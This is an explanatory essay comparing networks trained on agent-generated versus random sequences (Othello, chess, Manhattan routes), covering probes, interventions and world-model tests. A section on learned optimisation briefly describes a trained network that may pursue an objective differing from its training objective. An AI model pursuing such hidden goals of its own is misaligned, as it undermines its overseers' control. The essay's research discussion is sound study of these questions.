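# Training the same model on agent-generated and on non-agentic data: what the controlled comparisons show

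## What these experiments compare, and why

A neural network that learns to predict sequences can train on nearly any record of events, such as sentences, chess games, taxi routes or strings of brackets. Researchers can therefore run a controlled experiment by training the same network design twice, once on records that goal-seeking players or planners produced and once on sequences that no such agent produced. They then apply the same measurement to both networks. The best-known case compares training on championship games of the board game Othello with training on random but legal games.

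People disagree about where goals in artificial systems come from. Networks trained only to predict human text can write plans and argue for ends, and this behaviour could come from the text, which people wrote for their own reasons, or from the training process. Changing the data while keeping the process fixed could help settle the question, but most of the experiments measured whether the network had learned the rules of the small world it was trained on.

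The experiments vary the *corpus*, which is the whole set of sequences on which a model trains, and keep the *learner* fixed. The learner is everything apart from the data, namely the network's architecture, the training objective and the optimiser, which is the procedure that adjusts the network's weights. *Agent-generated data* are sequences whose steps a person or program chose in order to reach a goal. *Non-agentic data* come from a process that pursues no goal, such as a program that picks uniformly at random among the legal moves. The distinction can be hard to draw, because a random walk can resemble a deliberate trip to the place where it ended.

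### One position, two records

Many of these studies write a chess move as the piece's starting square followed by its destination. A game in which each side advances the king's pawn two squares and then brings out a knight might begin e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6. White then has 27 legal moves, including five by the bishop on f1, which can go to e2, d3, c4, b5 or a6.

Strong players very often continue f1b5, the opening known as the Ruy Lopez, and often f1c4. They almost never play f1a6, because a black pawn then takes the bishop for nothing. A program that picks uniformly among the legal moves plays f1a6 exactly as often as f1b5, once in 27 times. A random game reaches this position by this order of moves only about once in 336,000 attempts, while expert games reach it routinely. The two records therefore differ sharply in *state coverage*, which is how much of the set of possible situations a corpus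 visits. Expert games mostly follow familiar lines, while random games are spread over positions that no competent player would allow.

In *next-token prediction*, a model learns to assign probabilities to the next token in a sequence, given the tokens before it. A token is one unit of the sequence, and in chess it can be a single square. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, writes this as a conditional distribution $p(x_i \mid x_1 \cdots x_{i-1})$, where each $x$ is a token. The training penalty is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the corpus. So after the token f1 in our position, an ideal predictor of the random program assigns a probability of one fifth to each of the five reachable squares, while an ideal predictor of experts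 assigns nearly all the probability to b5 and c4.

The expert's predictor therefore gives almost no probability to a6, or to f5, a square the bishop cannot reach. Balogh and Jelasity (2026) argue more generally, in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, that next-token training on high-quality games does not let a model tell illegal moves from strategically bad ones. Training on random games does, because every legal move eventually appears in them and no illegal move does.

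### Reading a network from the inside

Here, a *world model* is internal structure in a network that tracks the state of the environment and how each action changes it. For chess, that means a representation of the board that updates correctly when a piece moves. The network receives only the list of moves, so it would have to learn this representation from them.

One way to look for it is from outside, by checking the moves the model generates. Balogh and Jelasity describe the true rules as a function $W$ that maps a sequence of moves $s$ to the set $W(s)$ of valid next moves. They call a model *sound* if the move it generates belongs to $W(s)$ for every valid sequence $s$ that can be continued. A single illegal move after such a sequence disproves soundness, but a long run of legal moves doesn't show how the network produced them.

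A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read a chosen variable from a network's internal activations, the numbers that the network computes between input and output. In chess the variable is usually the content of a square, which has thirteen possible values (six piece types for each side, plus empty). The probe receives only the activations, not the board, so if it reliably identifies a white bishop on f1 and an empty square on d3 in games that it did not train on, the activations carry that information. This does not show that the network uses the information, and Balogh and Jelasity warn that probes can suggest a sound world model where there is none.

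An *intervention* tests whether the network uses the information a probe finds. The experimenter changes the activations partway through the computation and checks whether the output changes as a hypothesis predicts. Suppose the change makes the probe detect a white pawn on d3, which would leave the bishop able to reach only e2. If the network, given the token f1, then shifts its probability to e2, its predictions depend on the internal board. If it still predicts b5, what the probe found plays no part in the choice.

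The last term, *inductive bias*, is a learner's tendency to settle on one solution rather than another when the data fit both. For example, a stored table of openings and a procedure that updates a board can make identical predictions on every game in a corpus and differ only on new games. Some of a learner's bias comes from its design. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) tried to build in as little as they could for Othello by giving their network each move as an index number, with no information about which squares are adjacent. But every learner has some bias, so the results of a comparison that uses only one learner also reflect that learner's bias.

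### Rules and goals

Learning the rules of chess is different from acquiring a goal, though discussions of this work often confuse the two. The random program must follow all the rules but has no preference among outcomes, so a network can imitate it perfectly without having a preference either. Even excellent legal play is therefore evidence only about the network's world model, not about whether it has a goal.

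*Goal-directed structure* is internal structure that represents a target outcome and selects outputs because they lead to it. In a chess network, this might be a representation of a won position and a computation that favours moves leading there. Expert-like play does not establish that a network has this structure, since it may favour b5 simply because b5 follows the same four moves in thousands of recorded games. To show that the network has a goal, an experimenter would want to test it in positions far from the training data, where reaching the same outcome requires unfamiliar moves, or to show that intervening on the supposed target redirects its play.

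A network trained to predict a player's moves might represent the *player's* aim, because the aim helps predict the moves. It might do this separately for each game, and for both White and Black, without favoring either side. Much of the disagreement between the positions below is about whether this counts as the network having a goal.

### Three positions on where agency comes from

The first position holds that agency in a predictor is a copy of the agency in its data. Andreas gives the most exact statement. People who write have beliefs $B$ and desires $D$; from these they form an intention $I$ to communicate something, and the intention issues in an utterance $U$. The corpus contains only utterances, with the rest summed out:

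$$p(U)=\sum_{B,D,I} p(U\mid I)\,p(I\mid B,D)\,p(B,D).$$

The hidden variables still affect the statistics of the text. To continue a sentence that begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that", a good predictor needs some estimate of what else the author believes. Andreas therefore claims that language models sometimes infer approximate, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the text, and that these representations causally influence what the model writes. As a rough distinction, he defines a belief as a part of an agent's state that depends statistically on its past observations, and a desire as a part that is independent of those observations but strongly related to the agent's actions.

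Andreas does not attribute a purpose to the model as a whole. The training text comes from many authors who disagree, so there is no reason to expect one belief or aim across all of the model's outputs. The essay *Simulators* (2022), by the pseudonymous researcher janus, makes the same distinction between the model and the characters in its text. It calls the trained network a simulator, comparable to a law of physics, and the characters simulacra, comparable to the things the law governs. Just as the same physics governs people and rocks, janus argues, one predictor can simulate agents with any objective, at any level of skill up to the limit of the model's power, and can also simulate things that are not agents.

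A stronger version extends this to models further trained by reward. Scott Alexander, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, wrote that such training leaves the model a simulator and only changes which character it simulates. In 2026, Marks, Lindsey and Olah of the AI company Anthropic defended a more cautious version, the "persona selection model". They argue that one can explain an AI assistant's behaviour largely through the traits of a character that the network first learned to simulate from its original training text. They are less sure that this explanation is complete, and they leave open whether later training also adds goals beyond producing plausible text. The longer post from Anthropic describes two extremes, one in which the network has its own agency and only plays the part of the assistant, and another in which it resembles an operating system on which the assistant runs.

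If this first position is right, a network trained on random legal moves has no purposeful behavior to copy, so any goal-directed structure should appear only in the network trained on purposeful play.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) take the second position in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, putting more weight on the training process. They call a system an *optimiser* if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside it. The definition depends on internal structure, so a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle without searching for anything, is not an optimiser. Training is an optimiser because it searches for good weights, and when it produces a network that is also an optimiser, they call that network a *mesa-optimiser*. The network's objective may differ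 from the one used in training.

Why would training produce such a thing? Part of their answer is variety. Imagine an environment with $N$ kinds of situation, each needing a different policy. Training has $P$ bits of optimisation to spend. It can spend some of them, $f(x)$, on building a network that does $x$ bits of searching for itself whenever it runs. What remains has to be divided among all $N$ situations, whereas the network's own search applies in full to whichever situation comes up. The total for each situation is

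$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x.$$

If each further bit of search takes more to build than the last, and $P$ is large enough, the best $x$ satisfies $f'(x)=N$. Training should keep adding internal search until the next bit takes $N$ bits to build, so a more varied world favours more search. Hubinger and colleagues present this as a toy model and say that it rests on questionable simplifications. Their other main argument concerns inductive bias. Learners tend toward simple solutions, and a general method for solving mazes can have a shorter description than the list of turns through one long maze.

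Hubinger and colleagues give the training data, as well as the learner, a role in whether goals develop. They count the data as part of the task, and they expect a classifier trained on random noise to gain little from compression. They also suggest that a network trained on human-generated data may come to model humans, and may then reuse its machinery for reasoning about optimisers to do its own optimising. Andreas starts from a similar idea but stops at representations of other people's aims, whereas Hubinger and colleagues consider a network that ends up pursuing its own. Searching for strong moves does not help to predict the random chess program, because the only thing to work out is which moves are legal. Hubinger and colleagues offered their account as theory, partly because there was no general and precise definition of an optimiser with which to test a given network.

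The third position is that agency comes mainly from reward. *Simulators* describes an older assumption in AI safety research that reinforcement learning, in which a system acts and receives a score for the results, creates agents. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, is the most prominent defender of this position. In a 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he argued that large language models have no ground truth because they do not predict what will happen next in the world and so cannot be surprised by it. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that a model can predict a user's reply if asked, but Sutton did not accept this. According to StationLM's summary (2025), he also held that explicit goals and reward signals are fundamental to intelligence and that language models have no substantive goal beyond predicting the next token. In a later conversation, Sequoia Capital's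 *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and Javed, his former student, called for agents that learn continuously from their own experience rather than from people.

Sutton bases these arguments on what learning requires, not on measurements of a network's internals. In the chess example, they imply that neither network should have goals, however purposeful the games in its corpus, because neither ever made a move and lost a bishop as a result.

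### From chess to Othello

The experimental method was first developed for a different purpose. In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) tested how accurately a language model keeps track of the situation that a text describes. Ordinary language is too complex for this test, so they used chess, where the rules are simple and deterministic and the true board is always known. Their contribution was largely the notation, which names a move's starting square first. An experimenter can therefore give the model a game followed by f1 and see where it predicts that piece will go, with no extra apparatus. Predicting any of the five squares the bishop can reach shows that the model has kept track of it, but only b5 matches the expert's move. The same prompt therefore gives separate scores for tracking the board and for matching the player.

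Researchers still use chess. *Tracking World States with Language Models* (2025) judges models by the legal moves that remain open in the positions they predict, and Balogh and Jelasity train one architecture on both random and high-quality games. The two-corpus comparison, however, developed from the chess work by way of Othello. Li and colleagues credit the chess study as a major motivation and note that it did not examine what form any internal board might take. They chose Othello because its rules are simpler than those of chess and it still has far too many possible games to memorise, and they applied probes and interventions to the network's activations.

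They also trained on two corpora, one of championship games and one of random legal games. They said this was because of a trade-off between quality and quantity, since expert games are scarce but a program can generate millions of random ones. They noted that the human players presumably moved with intent to win and that the random games reflect no strategy, but they did not set out to test whether a network learns that intent. They tested both networks on whether the predicted move was legal.

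## Othello: championship games against random legal games

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board, and the player with more discs at the end wins. A move is legal only if the new disc traps opposing discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour. The trapped discs then change colour.

A list of moves therefore leaves most of the board unstated. Li and colleagues use a letter for the row and a number for the column, and a game starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4. Suppose Black opens at C5, which turns the disc on D5 black. White can then legally reply at C4, C6 or E6. Working out that C4 is legal requires knowing that D4 is black and E4 is white, but the record so far contains only the token C5.

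### Two corpora, one network

The championship corpus came from two online archives, one with 7,605 games and one with 132,921. Li and colleagues trained on four fifths of these, about 112,000 games. For the random corpus, they generated 20 million training games, about 178 times as many.

Li and colleagues trained a network called Othello-GPT separately on each corpus, starting from random weights each time. It is a GPT, the type of network behind ChatGPT, with eight layers. For each move so far, every layer revises a list of 512 numbers using information from the moves before it. The last layer's output is converted into a probability that the next move will be on each of the 60 squares that start the game empty.

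The test was whether the network's most probable move was legal at each turn of games held back from training. An untrained network picked an illegal move 93.29% of the time. Training on championship games reduced this to 5.17%, and training on random games to 0.01%. Because the test covers only the top choice, a network could pass it while still assigning a good deal of probability to illegal moves.

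Memorisation can't explain the result for random games. There are about 1.9 billion legal ways to play the first twelve moves of Othello, so by that point only a percent or two of new random games still match any of 20 million old ones. Li and colleagues also tested this directly by training a network on another 20 million random games, none of which opened with C5. This excluded a quarter of all possible games, but the network still erred only 0.02% of the time. They point out that some test *boards* may have occurred in training, because different orders of moves can lead to the same board, but the network never receives a board as input.

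They did not run this check on the championship games, where memorisation would help more. Strong players repeat the same openings, so a new championship game can match earlier ones for many moves.

### Finding the board

Next they trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the network's activations. A linear probe, which can only add up the activations with fixed weights, had an error of at least 20% on every layer of every network. A slightly more powerful probe with one hidden layer did much better on the trained networks. At the best layer, its error was 1.7% (about one wrong square per board) for the network trained on random games and 9.4% (about six) for the one trained on championship games.

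Two baselines help put both figures in context. A probe that always answers "empty" is wrong 47% of the time, and the probe with a hidden layer was wrong about 25% of the time on an untrained network, because even random weights preserve some information about the input moves. The championship network therefore carried a good deal of information about the board. When Li and colleagues repeated the probing with 100 random seeds, the error rates had standard deviations of at most 0.1 percentage points, so randomness in fitting the probes does not explain the gap between the two networks.

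### Changing a disc inside the network

To find out whether the network uses this information, Li and colleagues altered it. Ordinarily, training a probe adjusts the probe's weights until its answer matches the board. For the intervention they froze the probe and adjusted the activations $x$ until the probe reported a board $B'$ that differed from the real one in one square:

$$x' \leftarrow x-\alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p_\theta(x),B')}{\partial x}.$$

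Here $p_\theta(x)$ is the probe's prediction, $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far that prediction is from $B'$, and $\alpha$ sets the size of each step. One edit was not enough, because later layers also use the unedited activations for earlier moves and could restore the original disc. The researchers therefore repeated the edit at every layer from a chosen starting layer to the last.

In the example above, changing D4 from black to white after Black's opening should make C4 illegal for White, because a move there would no longer trap a black disc. It should also make B6, D6 and F6 legal. If the network uses its internal board to predict legal moves, it should stop predicting C4 and start predicting the other three.

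Li and colleagues ran 1,000 such tests on boards that can occur in legal play and 1,000 on boards that cannot. If $N$ moves were legal on the edited board, they took the network's $N$ most probable moves and counted as errors any illegal moves included and any legal moves left out. The network averaged 0.12 errors on the possible boards and 0.06 on the impossible ones. Without the edit, its predictions averaged 2.68 and 2.59 errors when scored against the same edited boards. The impossible boards are the stronger evidence because no training game contained one, so the network had to apply something like the rules to them.

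Li and colleagues take their intervention examples from the network trained on random games and give no separate scores for the championship network. The causal evidence for an internal representation of the board is therefore much stronger for the non-agentic corpus than for the agent-generated one.

### Mine and yours

The linear probes failed because of how the discs were labelled, although the failure had looked like a finding about how networks store information. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that the network stores each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than as black or white.

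A little algebra shows why this defeats a linear probe for colour. Let $c$ be $+1$ for a black disc and $-1$ for a white one, and let $t$ be $+1$ when Black is to move and $-1$ when White is. The network stores

$$m=c\,t,$$

which is $+1$ for "mine" whichever colour is to move. Recovering the colour requires the product $c=m\,t$, and a linear probe can only add. Because the turn alternates, the stored value matches the colour on half of the moves and reverses it on the other half. A probe with a hidden layer can do the multiplication itself, and Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, guessed that this was how the earlier probes had worked.

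With the new labels, linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy, up from at most 75% with the old ones. Interventions also became simpler, because Nanda and colleagues could add a fixed vector for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activations at each layer, without gradient descent. This method averaged 0.10 errors per case when they changed a disc's owner, compared with 0.12 for the older method. When they erased a disc, the average was 0.02 errors.

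They also found a limit to the board's role, because from about the thirtieth move onward the correct set of legal moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the complete board did. Most empty squares are legal late in the game, so a simpler rule may be enough, and Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network runs several procedures in parallel. The board still matters at that stage, since editing it changed the predictions as expected, with 0.112 errors compared with 1.988 without the edit.

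All of this concerns the network trained on random games. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) used the same labels and also trained on random legal moves. The word "mine" should not be read as a sign that the network takes a side, because the network predicts both players' moves and neither player in its training games had a goal. Whether a move is legal depends on whose turn it is, and "mine" is the shortest way to write that rule.

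### How much of the gap is the number of games?

The network trained on random games appears to have learned a better world model than the one trained on championship games. Later tests of compression and of play after forced detours, which researchers also ran on city-navigation models, also favored random play. But the skill of the players may not explain the difference, because Li and colleagues changed the quantity of the data along with its source, and the network trained on random games had 178 times as many games to learn from.

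In a student replication, Baldwin (2024) trained a network on 5 million random games, a quarter as many as Li and colleagues used. After 40 passes through these games, the network gave legal moves in 99.8% of positions.

| Experiment | Training games | Kind of game | Illegal predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | about 112,000 | championship | 5.17% |
| Baldwin | 5 million | random | 0.2% |
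| Li and colleagues | 20 million | random | 0.01% |

The rows come from training runs with different settings, so small differences between them mean little. Even the smaller random corpus has more than 40 times as many games as the championship corpus, so these figures cannot show how much of the gap comes from size. Measuring that would require the error after training on about 112,000 random games, which is missing here.

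Even if both networks had trained on the same number of games, their scores of 5.17% and 0.01% would not be comparable, because Li and colleagues tested each network on new games of its own kind. Championship games are probably an easier test. Their openings are familiar and experts agree on many moves, so a half-trained model can give a legal answer by repeating whatever usually comes next. That doesn't work in a random game, which soon reaches a position unlike anything in the corpus.

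A fair design would train on equal numbers of games and test each network on both kinds. *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (2024) covers one of the missing combinations. It used 1,000 random legal sequences to test a GPT trained on the human games. After 15 random moves, the model's next move was legal 88% of the time. That 12% error is more than double the 5.17% that Li and colleagues found on championship games, although the two are not strictly comparable because the lower figure averages over whole games. One would expect this drop if the network had learned the rules best in the positions that experts visit.

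A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Large language models learn to represent the world* argued that more expert games could never completely repair this. Top players avoid some stupid moves in every game, so no number of top-level games can rule out a rulebook identical to Othello's except that one such move is illegal in one position. This argument is close to Balogh and Jelasity's point about illegal and bad moves. The commenter still believed that a person who watched a thousand expert games would infer the true rules, because people expect rules to be simple and uniform.

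I think the disagreement is about inductive bias. A learner with a strong bias toward uniform rules should extend them to the moves that experts avoid, so its errors on random positions should keep falling as the number of expert games grows, while the errors of a learner without that bias should level off. Twenty million games between strong Othello programs would be enough to test this.

### How the random games were drawn

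Published descriptions of the random corpus disagree. Li and colleagues write that they sampled uniformly from the leaves of the game tree, where a leaf is one complete game. Nanda writes that the games were generated by choosing each next move uniformly at random from the legal moves, and Nanda and colleagues also describe the moves as uniformly chosen.

These are different procedures. Suppose a position offers two moves, one leading to a single possible finish and the other to three. A program that picks move by move plays each of them half the time. A program that picks uniformly among finished games plays the first move only a quarter of the time, because only one finished game in four contains it. In general, if $V(s)$ is the set of legal moves after the sequence $s$, and $L(s)$ is the number of complete games that begin with $s$, the two procedures give a move $m$ the probabilities

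$$p_{\text{move}}(m\mid s)=\frac{1}{|V(s)|},\qquad p_{\text{leaf}}(m\mid s)=\frac{L(sm)}{L(s)}.$$

The difference slightly affects the comparison with expert play. Sampling by leaves of the game tree favours moves that allow many continuations, and good Othello players also try to keep their own options open. A corpus sampled this way would therefore slightly resemble strategic play statistically, even though no player produced it.

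Li and colleagues probably sampled move by move. Sampling uniformly from all complete games would require counting the games that could follow each position, which is infeasible near the start of Othello. In one supplementary measurement, they compared the network's predictions with a uniform distribution over the legal moves, which is the right target only for move-by-move sampling. Martin Wattenberg also co-wrote both their paper and the later one that describes the moves as uniformly chosen. Under either procedure, the program did not choose moves to help either player win.

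### Changing the rules instead of the players

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) kept the players random and varied the game. They trained the same eight-layer design on several variants of Othello, using 20 million random games of each. In NoMidFlip, a move flips only the two outermost discs in a trapped line. In DelFlank, trapped discs are removed from the board, and a player may move to any square next to one of their own discs. Iago is ordinary Othello with the names of the squares scrambled.

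They also trained networks on equal mixtures of two games, without labels to indicate which game a sequence came from. To compare results across games with different numbers of legal moves, they used the score

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)}{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,U)},$$

where $P$ is the correct distribution over next moves, $Q$ is the network's, $U$ gives every move equal probability, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one distribution is from another. A perfect predictor scores 1 and a blind guesser 0. Every network scored above 0.98 on the games it had trained on. This is a stricter test than checking the top move, since a high score requires the right probability on every legal move.

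The mixed networks did not build a separate board representation for each game. Chawla and colleagues took the vector that means "mine" on a given square in ordinary Othello and added it while the network was predicting moves in a variant. This changed the predictions almost as well as the variant's own vector did. The vectors for ordinary Othello and Iago looked unrelated at first, but a single rotation aligned them almost perfectly.

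Many sequences are legal in both ordinary Othello and NoMidFlip but leave different discs on the board, so an ideal predictor has to estimate which game a sequence came from. If ordinary Othello offered eight legal moves at some turn and NoMidFlip ten, a move legal in both had probability one eighth under the first and one tenth under the second, so it favours ordinary Othello by ten to eight. These ratios multiply over the sequence. Chawla and colleagues found an estimate of which game was being played in the network's activations and traced it to a few components in the fourth and fifth layers. They then steered those components on ambiguous sequences and measured the probability the network gave to moves legal in only one of the two games. Steering one way raised the share of that probability on ordinary Othello's moves from 0.48 to 0.68, and steering the other way lowered it to 0.01.

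This resembles the inference that Andreas attributes to language models, except that the network infers a set of rules instead of an author's beliefs and desires. Trained only to predict next tokens, it inferred a hidden fact about the source of a sequence, and that inference controlled its output. The result also shows that finding an internal switch that redirects a network's behaviour is not enough to establish a goal, because the switch here selects between two sets of rules, and the programs that generated the games had no aims under either.

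The pairing of ordinary Othello with DelFlank provides evidence about state coverage. Random DelFlank games rarely stay legal under ordinary Othello for long. Out of 20 million, Chawla and colleagues expected about 19,500 to still be legal at move 5, about 19 at move 10, and at most one beyond move 12. On longer sequences legal in both games, the fifth layer represented the ordinary board with about 99% accuracy and the DelFlank board with only about 67%. The network had learned DelFlank very well, but it represented the DelFlank board less accurately in situations that the corpus almost never contained. Because no skilled player was involved, this result makes it more plausible that the championship network's errors also come from positions missing from its corpus and not from the players' purposes.

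Chawla and colleagues trained each network only once and did not include a corpus of expert play. Adding one would be an obvious next step. A network trained on an unlabelled mixture of expert and random games could predict moves better by estimating which kind of player made them, and the same methods could be used to look for that estimate.

### Legal moves and good moves

Li and colleagues compared what the two networks' predictions depend on. They took the network's most probable move and edited the internal state of each square in turn. They defined the importance of square $s$ as the resulting fall in the move's probability, $p_0-p_s$, where $p_0$ is the probability before the edit and $p_s$ the probability after it. They called the resulting picture of the board a latent saliency map.

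In the network trained on random games, the important squares were almost exactly those that made the move legal. In the network trained on championship games, those squares usually mattered too, but so did many others. Li and colleagues interpreted this as evidence that the championship network had learned to make strategically good moves, since expert choices depend on features of the whole board.

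That is a reasonable guess, but the probe that guides the edits was less accurate on the championship network, which could also explain the maps. An edit meant for one square may have disturbed others, making the map look more spread out whatever the network had learned. Even if the wider pattern is real, it is consistent with a network that has learned which moves experts tend to make on which boards, with no representation of winning.

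None of these Othello experiments tested for strategy or goals. Li and colleagues did not measure how well either network plays, and neither they nor the follow-up studies looked for whether the networks represent an outcome and choose moves to reach it. Nanda remarks that Othello-GPT was meant to play legal moves rather than good ones.

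## City routes: shortest paths against random walks

A program can plan as many purposeful routes through a city as an experimenter wants, whereas expert Othello games are scarce. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on planned routes and on random walks through Manhattan. They also devised stricter tests of whether a network has learned the rules of its world.

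### Three ways to cross Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues started from a public record of New York taxi rides in early 2014. They used only each ride's start and end points, not the streets the driver took, and matched these points to a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 street segments. Each segment leaves its intersection in one of eight compass directions.

They made three corpora from this map. The shortest-path corpus contains the shortest route between each pickup and drop-off, computed with a standard algorithm. For the noisy corpus, they lengthened the streets by random amounts to imitate traffic and found the shortest routes again under 50 different sets of delays. For the random corpus, a program started at a random intersection, picked a length between 3 and 100 moves, and chose uniformly among the available streets at each step.

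The shortest paths and noisy shortest paths are agent-generated data, but the random walks are not. Each walk does have a destination label, which names the intersection where the walk happened to end.

In every corpus a route consists of its origin, its destination, a list of directions such as N or SW, and an end marker. Vafa and colleagues trained a small and a large network with the GPT-2 architecture from scratch on each corpus, and analysed whichever predicted held-out routes better.

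### Why legal moves are a weak test

To define what such a network should learn, Vafa and colleagues described the city as a *deterministic finite automaton*, an abstract machine with a finite set of states $Q$, a set of tokens $\Sigma$, a starting state $q_0$, a set $F$ of accepting states, and a function $\delta$ that gives the next state for each state and token. In Manhattan, each state combines the taxi's current intersection and its destination, giving about 21 million states. A turn into a street that doesn't exist leads to a rejecting state that the machine can't leave.

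A network has recovered the automaton if, after any legal sequence, it can generate exactly the continuations that the automaton allows. Vafa and colleagues prove that this holds whenever the network's possible next tokens are always exactly the legal ones. But they use a variant of Connect-4 to show that a network with nearly perfect next moves can still be far from recovering the automaton.

In this variant, players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, so the only illegal move is to play in a full column. A model that gave each column a probability of one seventh, whatever had happened before, would have no information about the board. Yet on a board 1,000 rows high, its moves would be legal in more than 99% of positions, because columns rarely fill up before the end.

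Longer continuations reveal this model's flaw. If column 3 has room for two discs on one board and three on another, playing there three times in a row is legal only on the second. The Myhill–Nerode theorem guarantees that, if an automaton has no redundant states, any two distinct states have some continuation that is legal from only one of them. Vafa and colleagues call the shortest such continuations the boundary between the states, and base two measures on it.

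*Sequence distinction* applies to two sequences $s_1$ and $s_2$ that lead to different states $q_1$ and $q_2$. Let $B$ be the true boundary, meaning the shortest continuations that are legal from $q_1$ but not from $q_2$, and let $L(s)$ be the continuations that the network accepts after $s$. Recall is the share of the true boundary that the network reproduces:

$$\text{recall}=\frac{|B\cap(L(s_1)\setminus L(s_2))|}{|B|}.$$

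Precision, conversely, measures what share of the continuations that separate the two sequences for the network are actually legal only from $q_1$.

*Sequence compression* applies to two sequences that lead to the same state. The true boundary is then empty, so the network should accept the same continuations after both. Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 continuations after one sequence and checked them after the other, and a single disagreement reduced the pair's score to zero. A good score on one measure means little without the other. The Connect-4 model, for example, accepts every move everywhere, so it would score perfectly on compression, but its recall is zero for every pair of distinct boards.

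A trained network gives every token some probability, so Vafa and colleagues counted a continuation as accepted if the network gave each token in it a probability above 0.01.

### Good directions, poor scores

For pairs of places absent from its training data, 97% of the routes the shortest-path network generated were the shortest possible, but it still scored low on the new measures.

| Measure (Vafa and colleagues) | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
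|---|---|---|---|
| Top prediction is legal | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Probe finds current intersection | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Compression | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction precision | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Distinction recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes, no detours | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Valid routes, 10% random detours | 0.08 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes, 75% random detours | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |

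The last rows come from a detour test. At each step, with a fixed probability, Vafa and colleagues replaced the network's turn with a random legal one, always leaving a way to reach the destination within the length limit. In a harsher version, they used the legal turn that the network ranked lowest. With a 1% chance of this harsher detour at each step, the shortest-path network completed 66% of its routes. Routes in its corpus average about 38 turns, and $0.99^{38}$ is 0.68, so about two thirds of routes would have had no detour. The network probably failed on nearly all the others.

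Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map implied by each network's routes, adding a new street wherever a route could not follow a real one. Even the random-walk network's map contained impossible streets, some of which would need flyovers. As a control, they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network's errors, and this produced a much cleaner map. They concluded that the impossible streets were not just random errors by a network that had learned the correct map.

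### The same tests on Othello

The two networks that Li and colleagues trained on Othello differ even more sharply. The network trained on championship games scored 0.00 on compression and 0.27 on distinction recall, while the one trained on random games scored 0.98 and 1.00. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 10% of moves with random legal ones, the championship network completed 5% of its games legally and the random-game network completed 97%.

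In one respect, these tests favour networks trained on random data. Vafa and colleagues took the Othello test boards from 1,000 random games, so the network trained on championship games faced positions that strong players seldom reach. For the Manhattan compression test, they built routes by walking randomly backwards from a state, although they discarded walks containing a move to which the network assigned too low a probability. The detour test has the same bias, because the routes in the random corpus all wander and the shortest-path corpus contains no examples of recovering from a wrong turn.

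A person with a street map would cope with a detour, so the failures are real failures of generalisation. However, they do not show how well the shortest-path network represents Manhattan while it is following an ordinary route.

### More data, larger networks

The random-walk corpus held 91 million sequences, the noisy corpus 31 million and the shortest-path corpus 2.9 million. The shortest-path results come from a network with 89 million parameters (adjustable weights), and the other results from networks with 1.5 billion. The shortest-path and random-walk results therefore differ in the kind of route, the number of routes and the size of the network.

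The noisy corpus allows a cleaner comparison, because the network trained on it had the same 1.5 billion parameters as the random-walk network. It also trained on more tokens, about 8.4 billion over five passes through its data, while the random-walk network made a single pass through 4.7 billion. Neither network size nor total training can therefore explain why it scored 0.05 on compression while the random-walk network scored 0.50.

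That leaves the number of different routes, which was three times larger in the random corpus. The noisy corpus had ten times as many routes as the shortest-path corpus, yet recall rose only from 0.20 to 0.24 and compression fell. A further threefold increase alone seems unlikely to have raised recall to 1.00. But the noisy routes are variations on the same taxi trips, so variety rose less than tenfold. Training the small network on 2.9 million random walks would test this directly, but Vafa and colleagues do not report such a run.

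### A legal turn below the cut-off

The cut-off of 0.01 creates a separate problem. Suppose two routes, A and B, lead to the same intersection with the same destination to the north-east. A taxi may leave to the north, east or west, but not to the south. A network trained on efficient routes might give these probabilities:

| Turn | Legal? | After route A | After route B |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | yes | 0.800 | 0.810 |
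| East | yes | 0.185 | 0.178 |
| West | yes | 0.012 | 0.009 |
| South | no | 0.003 | 0.003 |

After both routes, the network ranks every legal turn above the illegal one, and the two sets of probabilities are nearly identical. But with a cut-off of 0.01, west is accepted after A and rejected after B. There is about a 30% chance that at least one of the 30 continuations sampled after A begins with west, in which case the pair scores zero. Each continuation then passes through many more intersections, where another borderline turn can also make the pair score zero.

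Distinction recall can be low even when the network predicts its corpus perfectly. The shortest-path corpus contains one route between any two places, so an ideal predictor might give north a probability of 1 at this intersection. If we compare this intersection with one where south is the only exit, the true boundary consists of north, east and west. The ideal predictor accepts only north, so its recall is one third. An ideal predictor of an undirected random walk would accept all three turns and have a recall of 1. Part of the gap in recall therefore reflects the route planner's strategy of using only some of the available turns, rather than the street map itself.

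Precision has the same weakness. If the ideal predictor predicts north from one place and east from another, north counts as a move that distinguishes the two places for the network, even when both have a street leading north.

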